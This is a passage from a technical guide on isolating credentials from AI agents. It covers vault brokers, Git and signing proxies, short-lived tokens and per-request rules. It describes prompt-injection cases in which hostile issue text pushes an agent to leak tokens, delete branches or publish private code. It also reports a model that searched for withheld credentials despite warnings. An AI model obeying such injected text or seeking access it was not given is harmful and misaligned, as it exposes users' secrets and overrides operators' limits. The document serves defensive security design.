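    if host not in session.reachable_hosts: block

    rule = session.rule_for(host)      # exact match on the whole name
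    if rule exists and
       request.authorization contains rule.placeholder:
        if request is not HTTPS on port 443: block
        secret = vault.fetch(session, rule.credential)
        if secret is none: block
        replace rule.placeholder with secret
            in request.authorization only

    response = send(request, to = host,
                    verify_certificate = yes,
                    follow_redirects = no)
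    if secret is not none: mask secret in response
    return response
```

The broker must compare the whole host name. A rule that only checked whether the name contained "api.github.com" would also match api.github.com.attacker.example, which someone else owns. For sandbox credentials, OpenAI accepts only exact host names, without wildcards, and supplies secrets only over HTTPS on ports 443 and 8443. The broker should also use the same host name to apply the rule, open the connection and check the certificate. If it applied the rule to the name in the "Host" header but connected to an address that the sandbox chose, code in the sandbox could put "api.github.com" in the header and have the token sent to another machine.

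The outline uses two lists of hosts, one for where the sandbox may connect and one for where each credential may be sent. Anthropic lets developers skip the second list by setting a credential's networking to "unrestricted", although it strongly recommends against this. Anthropic explains that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. If that policy is also unrestricted, an injected instruction can make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server. The proxy will replace the placeholder with the real token on the way, so the attacker will receive the token despite the vault.

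A token can leak even when a request goes to the correct host. The outsider in the running example asked the agent to post its token as a comment on the issue. The agent has only the placeholder, but suppose it puts the placeholder in the comment and sends that to api.github.com. A broker that replaces placeholders anywhere in a request to the correct host would publish the real token where the outsider can read it. A broker that replaces them only in the headers would publish the placeholder, which is a meaningless string.

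Anthropic lets developers choose whether the service substitutes the credential for its placeholder in a request's headers or body, and by default it does both. Anthropic warns that substitution in the body creates broader exposure, because agents often build the body from the content they are working on. Infisical describes Agent Vault as replacing the placeholder wherever it appears in the outbound request, so operators don't have to configure the broker for each service's login format. Before relying on this, operators should post a placeholder in a comment, using a disposable token, to see whether the real token appears.

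### Keeping the value from coming back

After the broker attaches the credential and sends the request, the service may reply with a redirect to a different host. A broker that followed the redirect with the same headers would send the token to that host. The broker should instead return the redirect to the program in the sandbox. If the program follows it, the new request contains only the placeholder and goes through the origin check again. Kenney and colleagues recommend that operators prevent redirects from moving credentials, but they did not test redirect chains in their own vault.

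A redirect address can itself be a credential. Some services answer a download request with a storage server address containing a temporary signature that gives access to the file. The sandbox needs this address to download the file directly. The broker could instead fetch the file and return only its contents, or the operator could accept the exposure because the signature covers a single file for a short time.

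Retries are safe when the program in the sandbox makes them, because each attempt passes through the same check. If the broker retries on its own, it should repeat the origin check and avoid repeating writes, for the same reason a tool proxy should.

If the broker cannot find a credential, it can block the request or forward it unchanged. Desai says that Onyx's proxy blocks it. Anthropic's service sends a placeholder unchanged if the host is not on the credential's list or the developer has disabled substitution in that part of the request. This reveals no secret, and an engineer who finds the placeholder in a service's error message knows which settings to check. The broker's own error messages should include the rule and the reason for the failure but omit the rewritten headers.

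A service's response can also include the credential it received. A debugging page may list the request's headers, and an error message may include the rejected token. The broker can catch simple cases by decompressing the response and masking exact copies of the secret, but this misses copies in another encoding. A host with even one page that echoes requests is therefore a poor choice to receive a credential.

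Login flows are a larger gap. A program may use its stored secret only to obtain a session token, which it then uses for all later calls. Anthropic's system substitutes the secret into outgoing requests but does not redact responses, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. The company advises developers to exchange the secret for a token themselves and store that token in the vault.

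Substitution also fails when the program processes the secret before sending it. Some clients check the secret's format at startup and reject the placeholder. When Git logs in over HTTPS, it usually joins the user name and token and encodes them in Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The placeholder's text then no longer appears in the header, so the broker must decode the header, replace the placeholder and encode the result again.

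Substitution does not work with request signing, because the client uses the secret to compute a signature and never sends the secret itself. If the client has only the placeholder, the signature it computes is wrong. Onyx's proxy and the one for Claude Tag also handle only HTTP and HTTPS. Anthropic says that SSH and native database protocols, for example, cannot cross its proxy, even to an allowed host.

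### Access attached to a repository at set-up

A platform can also give the agent a ready-to-use resource. For example, before the agent starts, a set-up program can use the credential to copy a repository into the sandbox. If the agent only has to read the code, nobody needs the credential again. The hosting platform Sufy offers this as a snapshot that it mounts before the sandbox starts.

An agent that has to push changes needs continuing access, so it is crucial to know where the token goes after set-up. Anthropic's engineering post describes the token as "wired" into the local Git remote but does not make clear where it is kept afterwards.

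*Managed Agents*, a copy of Anthropic's reference text in a public software package, gives a clearer account. According to *Managed Agents*, the service never places the token inside the container:

1. The developer's application supplies the token when it starts the session.
2. The service uses it to copy the repository into the sandbox. The agent receives the files.
3. The agent commits its fix and runs an ordinary Git push, without the token.
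4. Anthropic's Git proxy receives the push outside the sandbox, adds the token and forwards the push to GitHub.

On this account, the arrangement is an outbound proxy for a single repository, and the "wiring" means routing Git's traffic to it. This covers only part of the running example because, according to the same text, opening the pull request also requires GitHub's MCP server, which uses a separate credential from the vault. The agent would therefore push through the Git proxy and open the pull request through the tool proxy.

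Anthropic's other documents are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. *Accessing GitHub* says that the service uses the token for cloning and pushing, and that its API never returns the token. A developer can replace the token while a session is running, which is easy if a proxy holds it. But the page does not say where the service stores the token. For a related product, Claude Code on the web, Anthropic states that GitHub credentials never enter the session's virtual machine when Anthropic hosts it.

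Such a proxy can also check a request before it attaches a token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how this works in Claude Code on the web. Git in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a custom credential of limited scope. The proxy checks this credential and the content of the push, for instance whether it goes only to the branch set for the session, and then attaches the real token. A thief who copied the limited credential could not use it at GitHub.

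There is little independent evidence on the hosted agent service. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by hi120ki, repeats that the service embeds the token in the Git remote but concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach any credentials. Both can be true only if the remote contains something other than the usable token. The review relies on Anthropic's descriptions and reports no inspection of the remote. Pluto Security ran commands inside a sandbox and found that the agent can read environment variables and mounted files, but it reports no test with a mounted repository. The agent could therefore read any token in the repository's configuration file, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown that the file contains none.

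Anthropic's written claim is specific enough to rely on for a first design, and a customer can easily check it by mounting a test repository and searching for the token in the repository's configuration, Git's global configuration and Git's credential helpers. The command that lists Git remotes prints in full any token in their addresses.

Other platforms do put the token in the sandbox. LangChain's managed agents can receive the GitHub token as an environment variable. The runtime keeps the token out of the saved conversation state, but any command the agent runs can still print it. An NVIDIA tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox also sets the developer's GitHub token as a variable inside the sandbox. To the agent, these set-ups look the same as Anthropic's, because a push works without a login prompt in all of them.

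Set-up access suits repositories, file storage and other resources that a program can mount. It can also suit databases, because a proxy outside the sandbox can log in with the real password and accept connections from that one sandbox without a password. Set-up access covers only what the operator attached, so a project that pulls in code from a second private repository will fail until the operator attaches that one too. Anthropic accepts only HTTPS addresses for repositories, not SSH ones.

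The proxy should handle redirects and errors the way any outbound proxy does. Git LFS, an extension for large files, needs extra attention because the server may return a separate download address and a temporary login header for it. Unless the proxy downloads the file itself, that header ends up in the sandbox.

### A service that signs with its own key

For credentials that are private keys, the usual solution is to send the data to the key. SSH agents have worked this way for decades, and the method also suits signed commits, software releases, client certificates and cloud services that require signed requests. For a signed commit in the running example, the steps are:

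1. The agent prepares the commit. The sandbox holds the commit's content and the public key, which is not secret.
2. Git sends the content to the signing service through a connection that the operator has opened into the sandbox.
3. The service checks whether this session may sign this kind of content, and signs it with the private key.
4. The service returns the signature, and Git adds it to the commit.

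Nobody can calculate the private key from the signature, so showing the response to the model does not expose the key. But anyone who obtains a signed request to a cloud service can use it until it expires, so the signing service should set short expiry times and sign only what the task needs.

The signing scheme of Amazon Web Services shows why a placeholder cannot replace this pattern. The client proves that it has a secret it shares with the service by computing a chain of HMACs. An HMAC combines a key with a message so that only someone with the key can produce the right result.

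```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

Amazon repeats the signature calculation and compares the results. If the sandbox starts from a placeholder, every later value is wrong, and the proxy cannot fix the signature by replacing text. It would have to sign the whole request again with the real secret. For such cases, OpenAI advises keeping the credential in the developer's own application and letting the agent call the operation as a tool. A broker could also send the sandbox the derived key k4, which works only for one date, region and service. But k4 would then be a short-lived credential that code in the sandbox could read and use to sign anything within those limits.

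A signing service is safer if it receives the full content and computes the hash, a short fingerprint of the data, itself. Many signing functions accept only a hash, and a service that signs any hash cannot distinguish a commit from a login or a payment.

Signing does not help with services that accept only passwords or bearer tokens, and it gives only partial protection when the signature is just the first step of a login. A GitHub App, for example, signs a short statement with its private key and exchanges it for an ordinary access token. If the agent performs that exchange, the private key stays safe but the agent receives a usable token, so the broker should perform the exchange and keep the token.

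Retries usually need a new signature because the old one includes the time. The service should treat each retry as a new request and check it again. Its error messages should give the reason for a refusal but leave out intermediate values such as k4.

### A short-lived token that the agent can read

Some programs need a real credential in their own memory. A database client that uses its native protocol, or a program that pins certificates, may not work with any of the operator's proxies. The operator can then give the agent a short-lived token with few permissions. This limits what a thief can do with the token but does not prevent anyone from reading it.

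The sandbox usually starts with an identity token from its platform, like the one a broker uses to log in to a vault. It exchanges this token at an issuing service for an access token to one outside service, and the program in the sandbox then logs in to that service directly. The issuing service creates these short-lived credentials using a more powerful one, such as a database administrator's password, which it keeps. Cloudflare says the main drawback is that many outside services do not accept identity tokens. For those services, the platform's developers have to build and run their own exchange service.

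In a simple setup with Creddy, a small tool that issues tokens to agents, a script requests a GitHub token of limited scope and sets it as an environment variable before Claude Code starts. The agent can then use GitHub as usual, but it can also read the token by printing the variable.

An attacker may have access for longer than the token's stated lifetime. If code in the sandbox can repeat the request to the issuing service, an attacker who controls that code can obtain new tokens until the session ends. A refresh token in the sandbox is worse, because the attacker could use it to renew access from another machine. The operator should keep refresh tokens outside the sandbox, allow renewal only while the session is running, and revoke the last token when the session ends. These limits have to be in place before the first job that outlasts its token, because that job will need renewal.

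A short-lived, narrowly scoped token works with nearly all protocols because the client holds the genuine credential. This also means that nothing sits between the client and the service to correct mistakes. The client may follow a redirect and send the token to another host, print it in an error, or record it during a retry. The harness can mask the token in tool output before it reaches the log, but masking can miss a token that code has already encoded. Whether the short life and narrow scope are enough depends on what an attacker could do before the token expires.

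### What each part holds

The table assumes that the harness runs outside the sandbox and that the operator has blocked direct routes out of it. In the table, a thief is someone who copies the values a component holds. Someone who takes control of the component can also make it send requests.

| Pattern | What the sandbox holds | What the harness holds | What a thief gains from the sandbox | What a thief gains from the harness |
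|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool proxy | No credential for the service | A session token | Nothing that works at the service | Authenticated tool calls through the proxy, if the thief can reach it, until the session ends |
| Outbound proxy | A placeholder or nothing, and sometimes a login for the proxy | No credential for the service | Nothing that works at the service; from inside the sandbox, authenticated requests to the bound hosts | No credential; with control of the harness, the same requests by running commands in the sandbox |
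| Access attached at set-up | The files, and sometimes a limited login for the proxy | No credential for the service | The files, and pushes through the proxy if it accepts the thief's connection; the real token if set-up left it in the sandbox | Any file contents that passed through as tool output |
| Signing service | The public key, a connection to the service and finished signatures | No private key, but any signatures in tool output | Use of finished signatures until they expire; from inside the sandbox, new signatures that the policy allows | Use of any signatures it recorded |
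| Short-lived token | The real token, and often a means of renewing it | A copy if the token appears in tool output | Everything the token permits, from any machine that the service accepts, until it expires or somebody revokes it | The same, if the harness has a copy |

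## What an agent can still do without reading the credential

An attacker who cannot read a credential may still get the agent to use it. In the running example, suppose the operator has moved the GitHub token into a vault and the outsider files another issue, this time telling any automated assistant to delete the "release" branch because it is obsolete, or to copy the company's private payroll code into a public pull request "for comparison". If the agent obeys, it sends ordinary requests to api.github.com, and the broker attaches the real token because the host is correct.

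A credential can lead to four kinds of harm, and keeping it in a vault affects each one differently.

| Harm | In the running example | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the value | The outsider obtains the token | Prevents it, as long as the token stays in the vault |
| Use after the session ends | The outsider logs in a week later from another machine | Prevents it, because the outsider has nothing to log in with |
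| Use at another service | The outsider tries the token at a second service that accepts it | Prevents it, because the broker attaches the token only to requests for GitHub |
| Harmful use through the broker | The agent deletes the branch or publishes the payroll code | None, because the broker authenticates the request |

If a token has administrator rights, an agent can use it through the broker to give an outsider lasting access to a repository. The agent can invite the outsider's account or register the outsider's public key there, and the outsider never has to see the token.

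In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers demonstrated the publishing attack on their own test repositories. They connected Claude 4 Opus to GitHub's official MCP server, gave it access to a public repository and several private ones, and placed a hostile issue in the public one. The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues, but it also read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

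Nobody stole a token in the GitHub MCP attack, and the researchers did not blame the MCP server's code. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the attack to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A vault removes none of these, and it would have authenticated every call. The attack was a single demonstration with a model from May 2025, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

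### Threat ratings before and after a vault

The threat ratings by Kenney and colleagues follow the same pattern. The table lists all eight. Its last column, which is not in the paper, matches each threat to the harm it mainly leads to.

| Threat | Before the vault | After | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | Theft |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 | Theft |
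| Credential sent to another host | 20 | 4 | Theft, use at another service |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 | Theft |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | Use after the session |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | Harmful use through the broker |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 | Harmful use through the broker |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 | Mostly failed calls |

The two highest remaining scores in the paper concern token permissions and prompt injection. A vault does not change what the outside service permits, so a token with write access keeps that access. Prompt injection targets the agent's choice of action, and according to the paper, no known published defence fully prevents it.

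Because each score is the product of two ordinal ratings, equal drops don't necessarily mean equal improvements. The over-privileged connector's drop from 20 (which can only be 4 times 5) to 15 (3 times 5) is probably a single step on one scale, while the drop for a pasted secret takes at least five steps.

The authors had a reason to overstate the benefits of their employer's vault, so their finding that it barely helps with excessive privileges is more credible than the large drops they report. They recommend running an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent with a vault, which would measure the remaining risk instead of estimating it.

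### Controls on the action itself

Preventing harmful use requires limits on what the agent can do with a credential. Operators can enforce them in several places.

| Control | Where it takes effect | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The outside service | GitHub refuses the deletion if the token lacks that permission |
| Separate read and write identities | The outside service, according to the credential the broker attaches | An agent that only sorts issues cannot change anything |
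| Rules on method, path and volume | The broker | The broker refuses the deletion before it fetches the token |
| Human approval | The broker before it sends a request, or the service before it merges a change | A person sees the request and can refuse it |
| Rate limit | The broker or the service | The agent cannot open hundreds of pull requests |
| Revocation | The issuer for the token, the broker for a single session | The agent can make no further calls |

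The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that where a control is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A check in the harness covers tool calls, but a script in the sandbox may send requests that never appear as separate tool calls. An outbound proxy receives those requests but usually not the user's instructions. If an outsider's text prompts an agent to delete a branch, GitHub can identify the account and the branch but not the source of the instruction.

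An operator can limit a token only as finely as the service's scopes allow. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do what its owner can, within the scopes or permissions set for it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git references* lists the same permission, write access to "Contents", for creating, updating and deleting a branch. This permission alone therefore cannot let an agent push a fix without also letting it delete a branch.

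Separate identities help here because opening a pull request requires write access to "Pull requests", a different permission from the one needed to delete a branch. The operator could give the Git proxy a token for pushing and the broker a second token that can only open pull requests. GitHub would then refuse the deletion even if the broker let it through. The Git proxy would still have to check each push, because a push can also delete a branch.

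GitHub separates reading from writing more strictly in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside automated repository jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent without secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues or add objectionable links. The agent can therefore only read from GitHub and propose changes:

1. The agent sends its proposed changes to a buffer while it works.
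2. After the agent exits, a program discards types of change that the workflow's author did not allow, and enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run.
3. Further checks moderate the content and remove secrets.
4. According to GitHub, a separate job with its own limited permissions applies the changes that remain.

The drawback is that the agent cannot respond to the results of its changes. If the tests on its pull request fail, fixing the failures takes another run.

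Repository rules can also protect branches. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule, on by default in new rulesets, that lets only accounts with bypass permission delete the branches a ruleset targets. If the agent's account has no bypass permission, the rule blocks deletions made through the broker, through the Git proxy or with a stolen token.

Human approval only prevents harm if it comes before the harmful action. Required reviews on GitHub control whether a pull request can be merged, but a pull request in a public repository is visible as soon as the agent opens it. To protect the payroll code, the broker would have to hold the request until someone approved it. That person should see the request itself, since the model's description of it may repeat the attacker's false explanation.

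Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve actions such as transfers, deletions, publication and bulk exports. If people have to approve much more than that, they may stop paying attention. Invariant Labs notes that many users already choose "Always Allow" and no longer watch individual actions.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy system that avoids asking the user. Before the agent starts work, a language model writes a policy for the task from the user's prompt and the tool documentation. The system checks every proposed call against the policy and returns refusals to the agent so that it can try something else. The outsider's issue cannot influence the policy, because the model writes it before the agent reads the issue. But a developer who asks an agent to "deal with the new issue" has said little about what the agent may do, so the policy may be too loose or too strict.

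Rate limits mainly help against bulk harm, since a single deletion stays within any useful limit. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which runs on a separate machine from the agent, counts calls to each tool over a fixed period. It does not count refused calls, so an attacker cannot use up the allowance with them. Revoking access stops further calls but cannot restore a deleted branch or make published code private again.

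### A broker rule for one pull request

The earlier outline of a broker checked the host and then attached the token. A rule for the running example also needs to check the method, the path and part of the body. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* gives the method and path for opening a pull request, and GitHub's reference for branches gives those for deletion. The operator could write:

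```
credential: github-pull-requests
host: api.github.com
allow:
  - method: POST
    path: /repos/example-org/shop/pulls
    permitted_fields: title, body, head, base
    head: fix-412
    base: main
    limit: 1 successful request per session
otherwise: refuse
```

The agent's two requests then have different outcomes:

```
POST   /repos/example-org/shop/pulls                    allowed
DELETE /repos/example-org/shop/git/refs/heads/release   refused
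```

For the pull request, the broker confirms that the method and path match a rule, the body contains only permitted fields, and the branches are the ones the operator named. It then fetches the token from the vault and forwards the request. For the deletion, the broker finds no rule with that method and path, so it refuses the request without fetching the token, records the attempt and returns an error to the agent.

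The last line of the rule matters most, because a list of forbidden requests would miss any the operator had not thought of. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a similar approach in OpenShell. OpenShell's proxy decrypts each request to web services with such rules, checks the method and path, and denies connections to destinations that no policy covers. An example in NVIDIA's *Policy Advisor* allows GitHub's command-line program to write files in the documentation folder of one repository. The example sets no condition on the request body, so a rule like the one above needs a broker that can also parse the body.

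The broker has to decode any encoded characters in the path and resolve segments such as ".." before comparing it with the rule. It should then forward the resolved path, because the service might otherwise interpret the request differently.

GitHub also offers a second interface that uses GraphQL, a query language. agentsh's *Policy Reference*, the documentation of a small sandboxing project, warns that GraphQL services put every operation behind one path and name the operation in the request body. If an operator allowed POST requests to that path, the agent could delete the branch through it. The rule above refuses these requests, but some commands in GitHub's own command-line program depend on GraphQL, so the agent may have to use the ordinary web interface instead.

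### What an action check can guarantee

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an action check as a function outside the model:

```
σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny
```

The context includes the caller's identity and the session's scope. The paper's theorem assumes that σ always gives the same answer for the same input, does not use a language model, and checks every call. Under these assumptions, no call that σ denies can run, whatever the model writes. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper calls it a guarantee about authorization rather than about the model's behaviour. The hard part is routing every call through σ and writing σ so that it denies the right calls.

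*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a test of such a check with human attackers and a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, the attackers manipulated the model 74.6 per cent of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group had no success in 879 attempts. This is good evidence that a check outside the model can stop an attack even when the model has been manipulated. But the paper tests the system it presents. The attackers' success rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the policy would block, since a policy that refused every request would also reduce that rate to zero.

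Even a correct check cannot cover everything in an allowed request. A pull request's description is free text, and its branch can contain any code the agent pushed. In 2025, GitHub began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets (GitHub, 2025). This can catch a token that an agent pastes into a comment, but not payroll code, which contains nothing that looks like a credential.

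To prevent the payroll leak, the operator has to restrict what the agent can read before it publishes. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. A check that enforces this rule has to track earlier calls, because reading the payroll code and opening a pull request may each be permitted on their own. The rule fails if someone has already copied both repositories into the sandbox, since the agent can then read the private files without making a call.

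*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two systems with more detailed checks. ToolFence verifies where sensitive arguments came from, and VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. Both depend on observing tool calls, so a script that combines several steps could hide the connection between them. For an agent that reads text from strangers, a simpler protection is to give it no access to private repositories.

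### Whether short-lived, narrow tokens are enough

Some designers rely on short-lived tokens with few permissions. Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025), from a company that sells login services, recommends tokens issued on behalf of a particular user and limited to the permissions that user granted. Logs can then link an action to a user instead of a shared key. In Auth0's design, a vault stores the tokens, and the developer's application gets an access token when it needs to make a call.

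The best argument for giving an agent a short-lived token with limited permissions is that the service enforces the limits however capable the model is. If a token has no permission to delete branches, GitHub will reject the deletion regardless of who holds the token or what is in the prompt. The operator also doesn't need a proxy that decrypts traffic. A broker that hides the token would not prevent harmful calls during the session, so it adds protection only for the few minutes before the token expires.

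Anthropic objects that limiting a token relies on guessing what a model can't do with it. An operator usually judges a permission by the uses that come to mind. Permission to push code to a branch may seem modest, but if a build system automatically runs code from that branch, the agent's code may gain access to the build system's credentials. A more capable model may find more of these routes with the same permission.

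*Credentials should never reach the model*, from DataRobot, a company that sells agent software, objects that an agent that fetches a short-lived token still holds a usable token. The company calls this "smaller window, same failure". A thief can use the token from another machine, where the broker can't enforce its rules or log the calls. Even if the token expires after five minutes, a program can make many calls per second until then.

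Neither company supports its argument with measurements, and Anthropic's argument also applies to its own solution. A model that can do unexpected damage with a limited token can do much of the same damage through a broker, because the requests carry the same permissions. The broker's main advantage is that the operator can enforce narrower rules than the service offers, such as allowing a push but not a deletion. A broker that checks only the host is a modest improvement over a token that expires in five minutes.

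The two approaches can be combined by keeping a narrow, short-lived token in the vault. If a program cannot work through a broker, a readable token is reasonable for reading data that would do little harm if it became public. Such a token is much harder to justify for write access, or for long jobs where the sandbox can keep renewing it.

### Whether a broker gathers every credential behind one target

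A broker that serves every agent can obtain every agent's credentials. Kenney and colleagues note that hosted agent platforms concentrate credentials like this, and attackers have broken into real secret stores. The broker also processes requests and responses that attackers can influence. If it fails, every agent stops, and engineers may be tempted to hand out raw tokens so that work can resume.

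An example with invented figures shows why this objection is serious. Suppose a company keeps each of its 100 credentials in a separate sandbox, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. The company should expect to lose five a year. Moving them all to a broker with a 1 per cent annual chance of complete compromise reduces the expected loss to one, but raises the chance of losing all 100 in the same year from practically zero to 1 per cent. A company that could recover from five separate thefts but not from losing everything might reasonably prefer the sandboxes.

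This calculation assumes that the sandboxes fail independently, which is unlikely. They often run the same software and model, and may read the same hostile web page, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Spreading out the credentials also adds 100 more places to steal them from and still leaves a central target, because some system has to put them into the sandboxes, and it normally gets them from a secret store.

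An operator can also split the broker into parts that handle different credentials. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the configuration determines which container receives which token. One proxy holds the token for the model provider, a separate gateway controls the credentials for MCP servers, and the agent's container has neither. These containers run on the same virtual machine, so an attacker who took over the machine could get all the tokens loaded there, but not tokens loaded only on other machines.

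Operators of larger services could run separate brokers for different customers, or for credentials that can move money. They could also have the vault release a credential only while a session that needs it is running. The vault would have to confirm with the scheduler that the session is running, because an attacker who controlled the broker could report fake sessions.

The objection that a broker concentrates credentials in one place is a good reason not to give a single broker permanent access to everything, but it doesn't justify putting raw tokens in sandboxes. Before putting a broker into service, its operator should work out how many credentials an attacker could collect by controlling it for an hour. If the attacker could collect all of them, the operator should first split it into several brokers.

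## What surveys and incidents show about agents and raw credentials

Developers and operators leave raw credentials where agents can read them. Researchers have found keys leaking from published add-ons and stored in plain files on a company's production machines, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported models that obtained credentials nobody meant them to have. A survey can estimate how common a weakness is in the collection it samples, but an incident shows only that a failure is possible. Companies report the failures they notice and rarely say how many sessions passed without one, and a company with poor monitoring may have nothing to report.

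### Skills that leak credentials

Chen and colleagues studied skills from SkillsMP, an open marketplace. On 12 February 2026 it held 170,226 current and past skills, from which they drew 17,022 at random. They narrowed this sample in three steps:

1. Automatic filters searched the skills' instructions and code for credentials that a skill might send, log or write to a file. They kept 3,156 skills.
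2. The researchers ran each of these skills with Claude Code in a separate container, using mock credentials. In 1,427 cases they saw signs of a leak.
3. Three of the authors compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged 907 skills harmless, because these sent a credential only where they had declared it and needed to. They classed 437 as vulnerable through the developer's carelessness and 83 as malicious.

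That makes 520 affected skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues between them.

The mock credentials looked like real providers' keys, and each carried a marker unique to one skill. The researchers placed them in environment variables, configuration files and command-line arguments, then checked network traffic, program output and unexpected files for the markers. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task that included hostile text, such as a web page telling the agent to output its API key. They manually reviewed any skill that exposed a credential in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

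Most of the careless leaks came from debug output. A developer writing a script may print a token to check that the login works. Nobody else sees it on the developer's own terminal, so it is easy to forget to remove the print statement before publishing the script. When an agent later runs the script, its framework captures the output and adds it to the model's context, as happened with the Google Workspace connector that printed its tokens.

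This kind of exposure accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in vulnerable skills (73.5 per cent), or 59 per cent of all issues when the 337 in malicious skills are included. Counting skills is more informative, because a single script may contain many print statements. Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 exposed credentials in their output. Those 352 are only 2 per cent of the whole sample, which fits the finding of *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that actual leaks of this kind are rare.

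The study also classes 89.6 per cent of the affected skills as exploitable, meaning that 466 of the 520 exposed a credential through at least one channel while they ran. The other 54 had a key written into their published files but did not leak it at run time. Across the whole sample, 2.7 per cent of skills exposed a credential while running. The test used mock keys, so it showed that an attacker could have read them, but nobody used them to log in to anything.

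Chen and colleagues say that these leaks occurred during normal execution. Their own results only partly support this:

| Behaviour in the container | Skills | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed a credential with hostile text, and in at most one ordinary run | 237 | All vulnerable |
| Exposed one in at least two ordinary runs and also with hostile text | 91 | 19 vulnerable, 72 malicious |
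| Exposed or sent one in at least two ordinary runs, but showed no leak with hostile text | 1,099 | 907 harmless, 181 vulnerable, 11 malicious |

The 237 skills in the first row are 46 per cent of the 520 affected. At most 283 leaked consistently in ordinary use. For the rest, an attacker would usually have to get the agent to read hostile text.

The 3.1 per cent figure may be too low because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a key from one variable to another, and the container tests had a two-minute limit. The figure also describes published skills rather than agents in use, so a skill that nobody installs counts as much as one with thousands of users. Other marketplaces may differ.

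The researchers always put the mock keys where the skill could read them, so the study shows what happens without a vault. If the variable had held a placeholder, the same print statement would have put a harmless string in the model's context. A token that a skill received by logging in could still leak, however. One skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private key to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine can usually read. A separate signing service would have kept that key out of the sandbox.

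A vault on the user's side would not have protected the credentials written into the published files of 107 skills, because anyone who downloaded a skill could copy its keys. Deleting a key from the original repository did not remove it from other people's copies, and the researchers found deleted keys in more than 50 of them. Only the issuer can make such a key useless, by revoking it. About 72 per cent of the cases with published credentials showed signs of AI-assisted development in their commit messages. The study doesn't give this figure for the other skills, so this doesn't show that AI assistants make the mistake more often than people do.

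One of the malicious skills, advertised as a weather forecast tool, sent the user's credential file to the attacker's server. If the file had contained only placeholders, the attacker would have gained nothing from it. But more than half of the 337 issues in malicious skills involved back doors or similar ways to run commands on the user's machine, which hiding the credentials does not prevent.

### Keys on a company's production machines

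Maiti, a security executive at a healthcare technology company, reports which credentials nine of the company's production agents could access. On 11 March 2026, the fleet's audit agent searched shell settings, command histories and configuration files for credentials and checked who could open those files.

On one machine, the shell's start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's model service. The shell loads them as environment variables, so programs the agent starts from that shell inherit all 12.

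On two machines, every user account could read the file with the agent's stored credentials. Maiti's table of findings lists one of these files under the machine with the 12 keys, but the text attributes it to a second agent. A third machine had an Amazon key in its shell start-up file. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

The audit agent fixed these four serious findings the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting the credential files to their owner. The restriction keeps out other accounts on the machine but not the agent, which normally runs under the owner's account. For the same reason, agents on the other six machines may have been able to read credentials there despite the clean results. Less severe findings, including a file with tokens in one agent's workspace, had not been fixed when the paper appeared. The procedure also saved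 backups of the start-up files, and the paper does not mention replacing the keys in them.

Maiti's proposed credential sidecar was still only planned, so the audit describes a fleet without a broker. The first image dates from 3 February 2026 and the paper from March, so the record covers fewer than 60 days, not the 90 stated in the abstract.

The audit is good evidence that a company can run agents in production with a dozen exposed keys and not know until it checks. It covers nine machines at one company, so it can't show how common this is. Maiti reports no theft or misuse of any of the keys.

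### Credentials that a model went looking for

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and its employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes several cases in which early versions of the model, with no attacker involved, obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them, including ones for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API.

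Anthropic investigated and concluded that the model had been trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. For example, when it lacked a Slack or GitHub login, it sometimes searched for one. It occasionally made such attempts even after the software around it had explicitly warned it not to work around an obstacle, so a written instruction was not reliable protection here either.

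An operator who lets an agent read only trusted documents removes the outsider in the running example. That operator still has a reason to isolate credentials, because in the Mythos cases an ordinary request from an employee was enough to start the search for them. Anthropic had not given the model these credentials, but the code it ran could evidently still reach them, so withholding a credential is not the same as isolating it.

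Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single model responses). The rate for obtaining credentials must be lower, because this figure covers restrictions of every kind and many of the attempts failed. Even so, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 100 attempts per million completions, and one long task may take an agent hundreds of completions. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal use, so it may not apply to agents doing other work.

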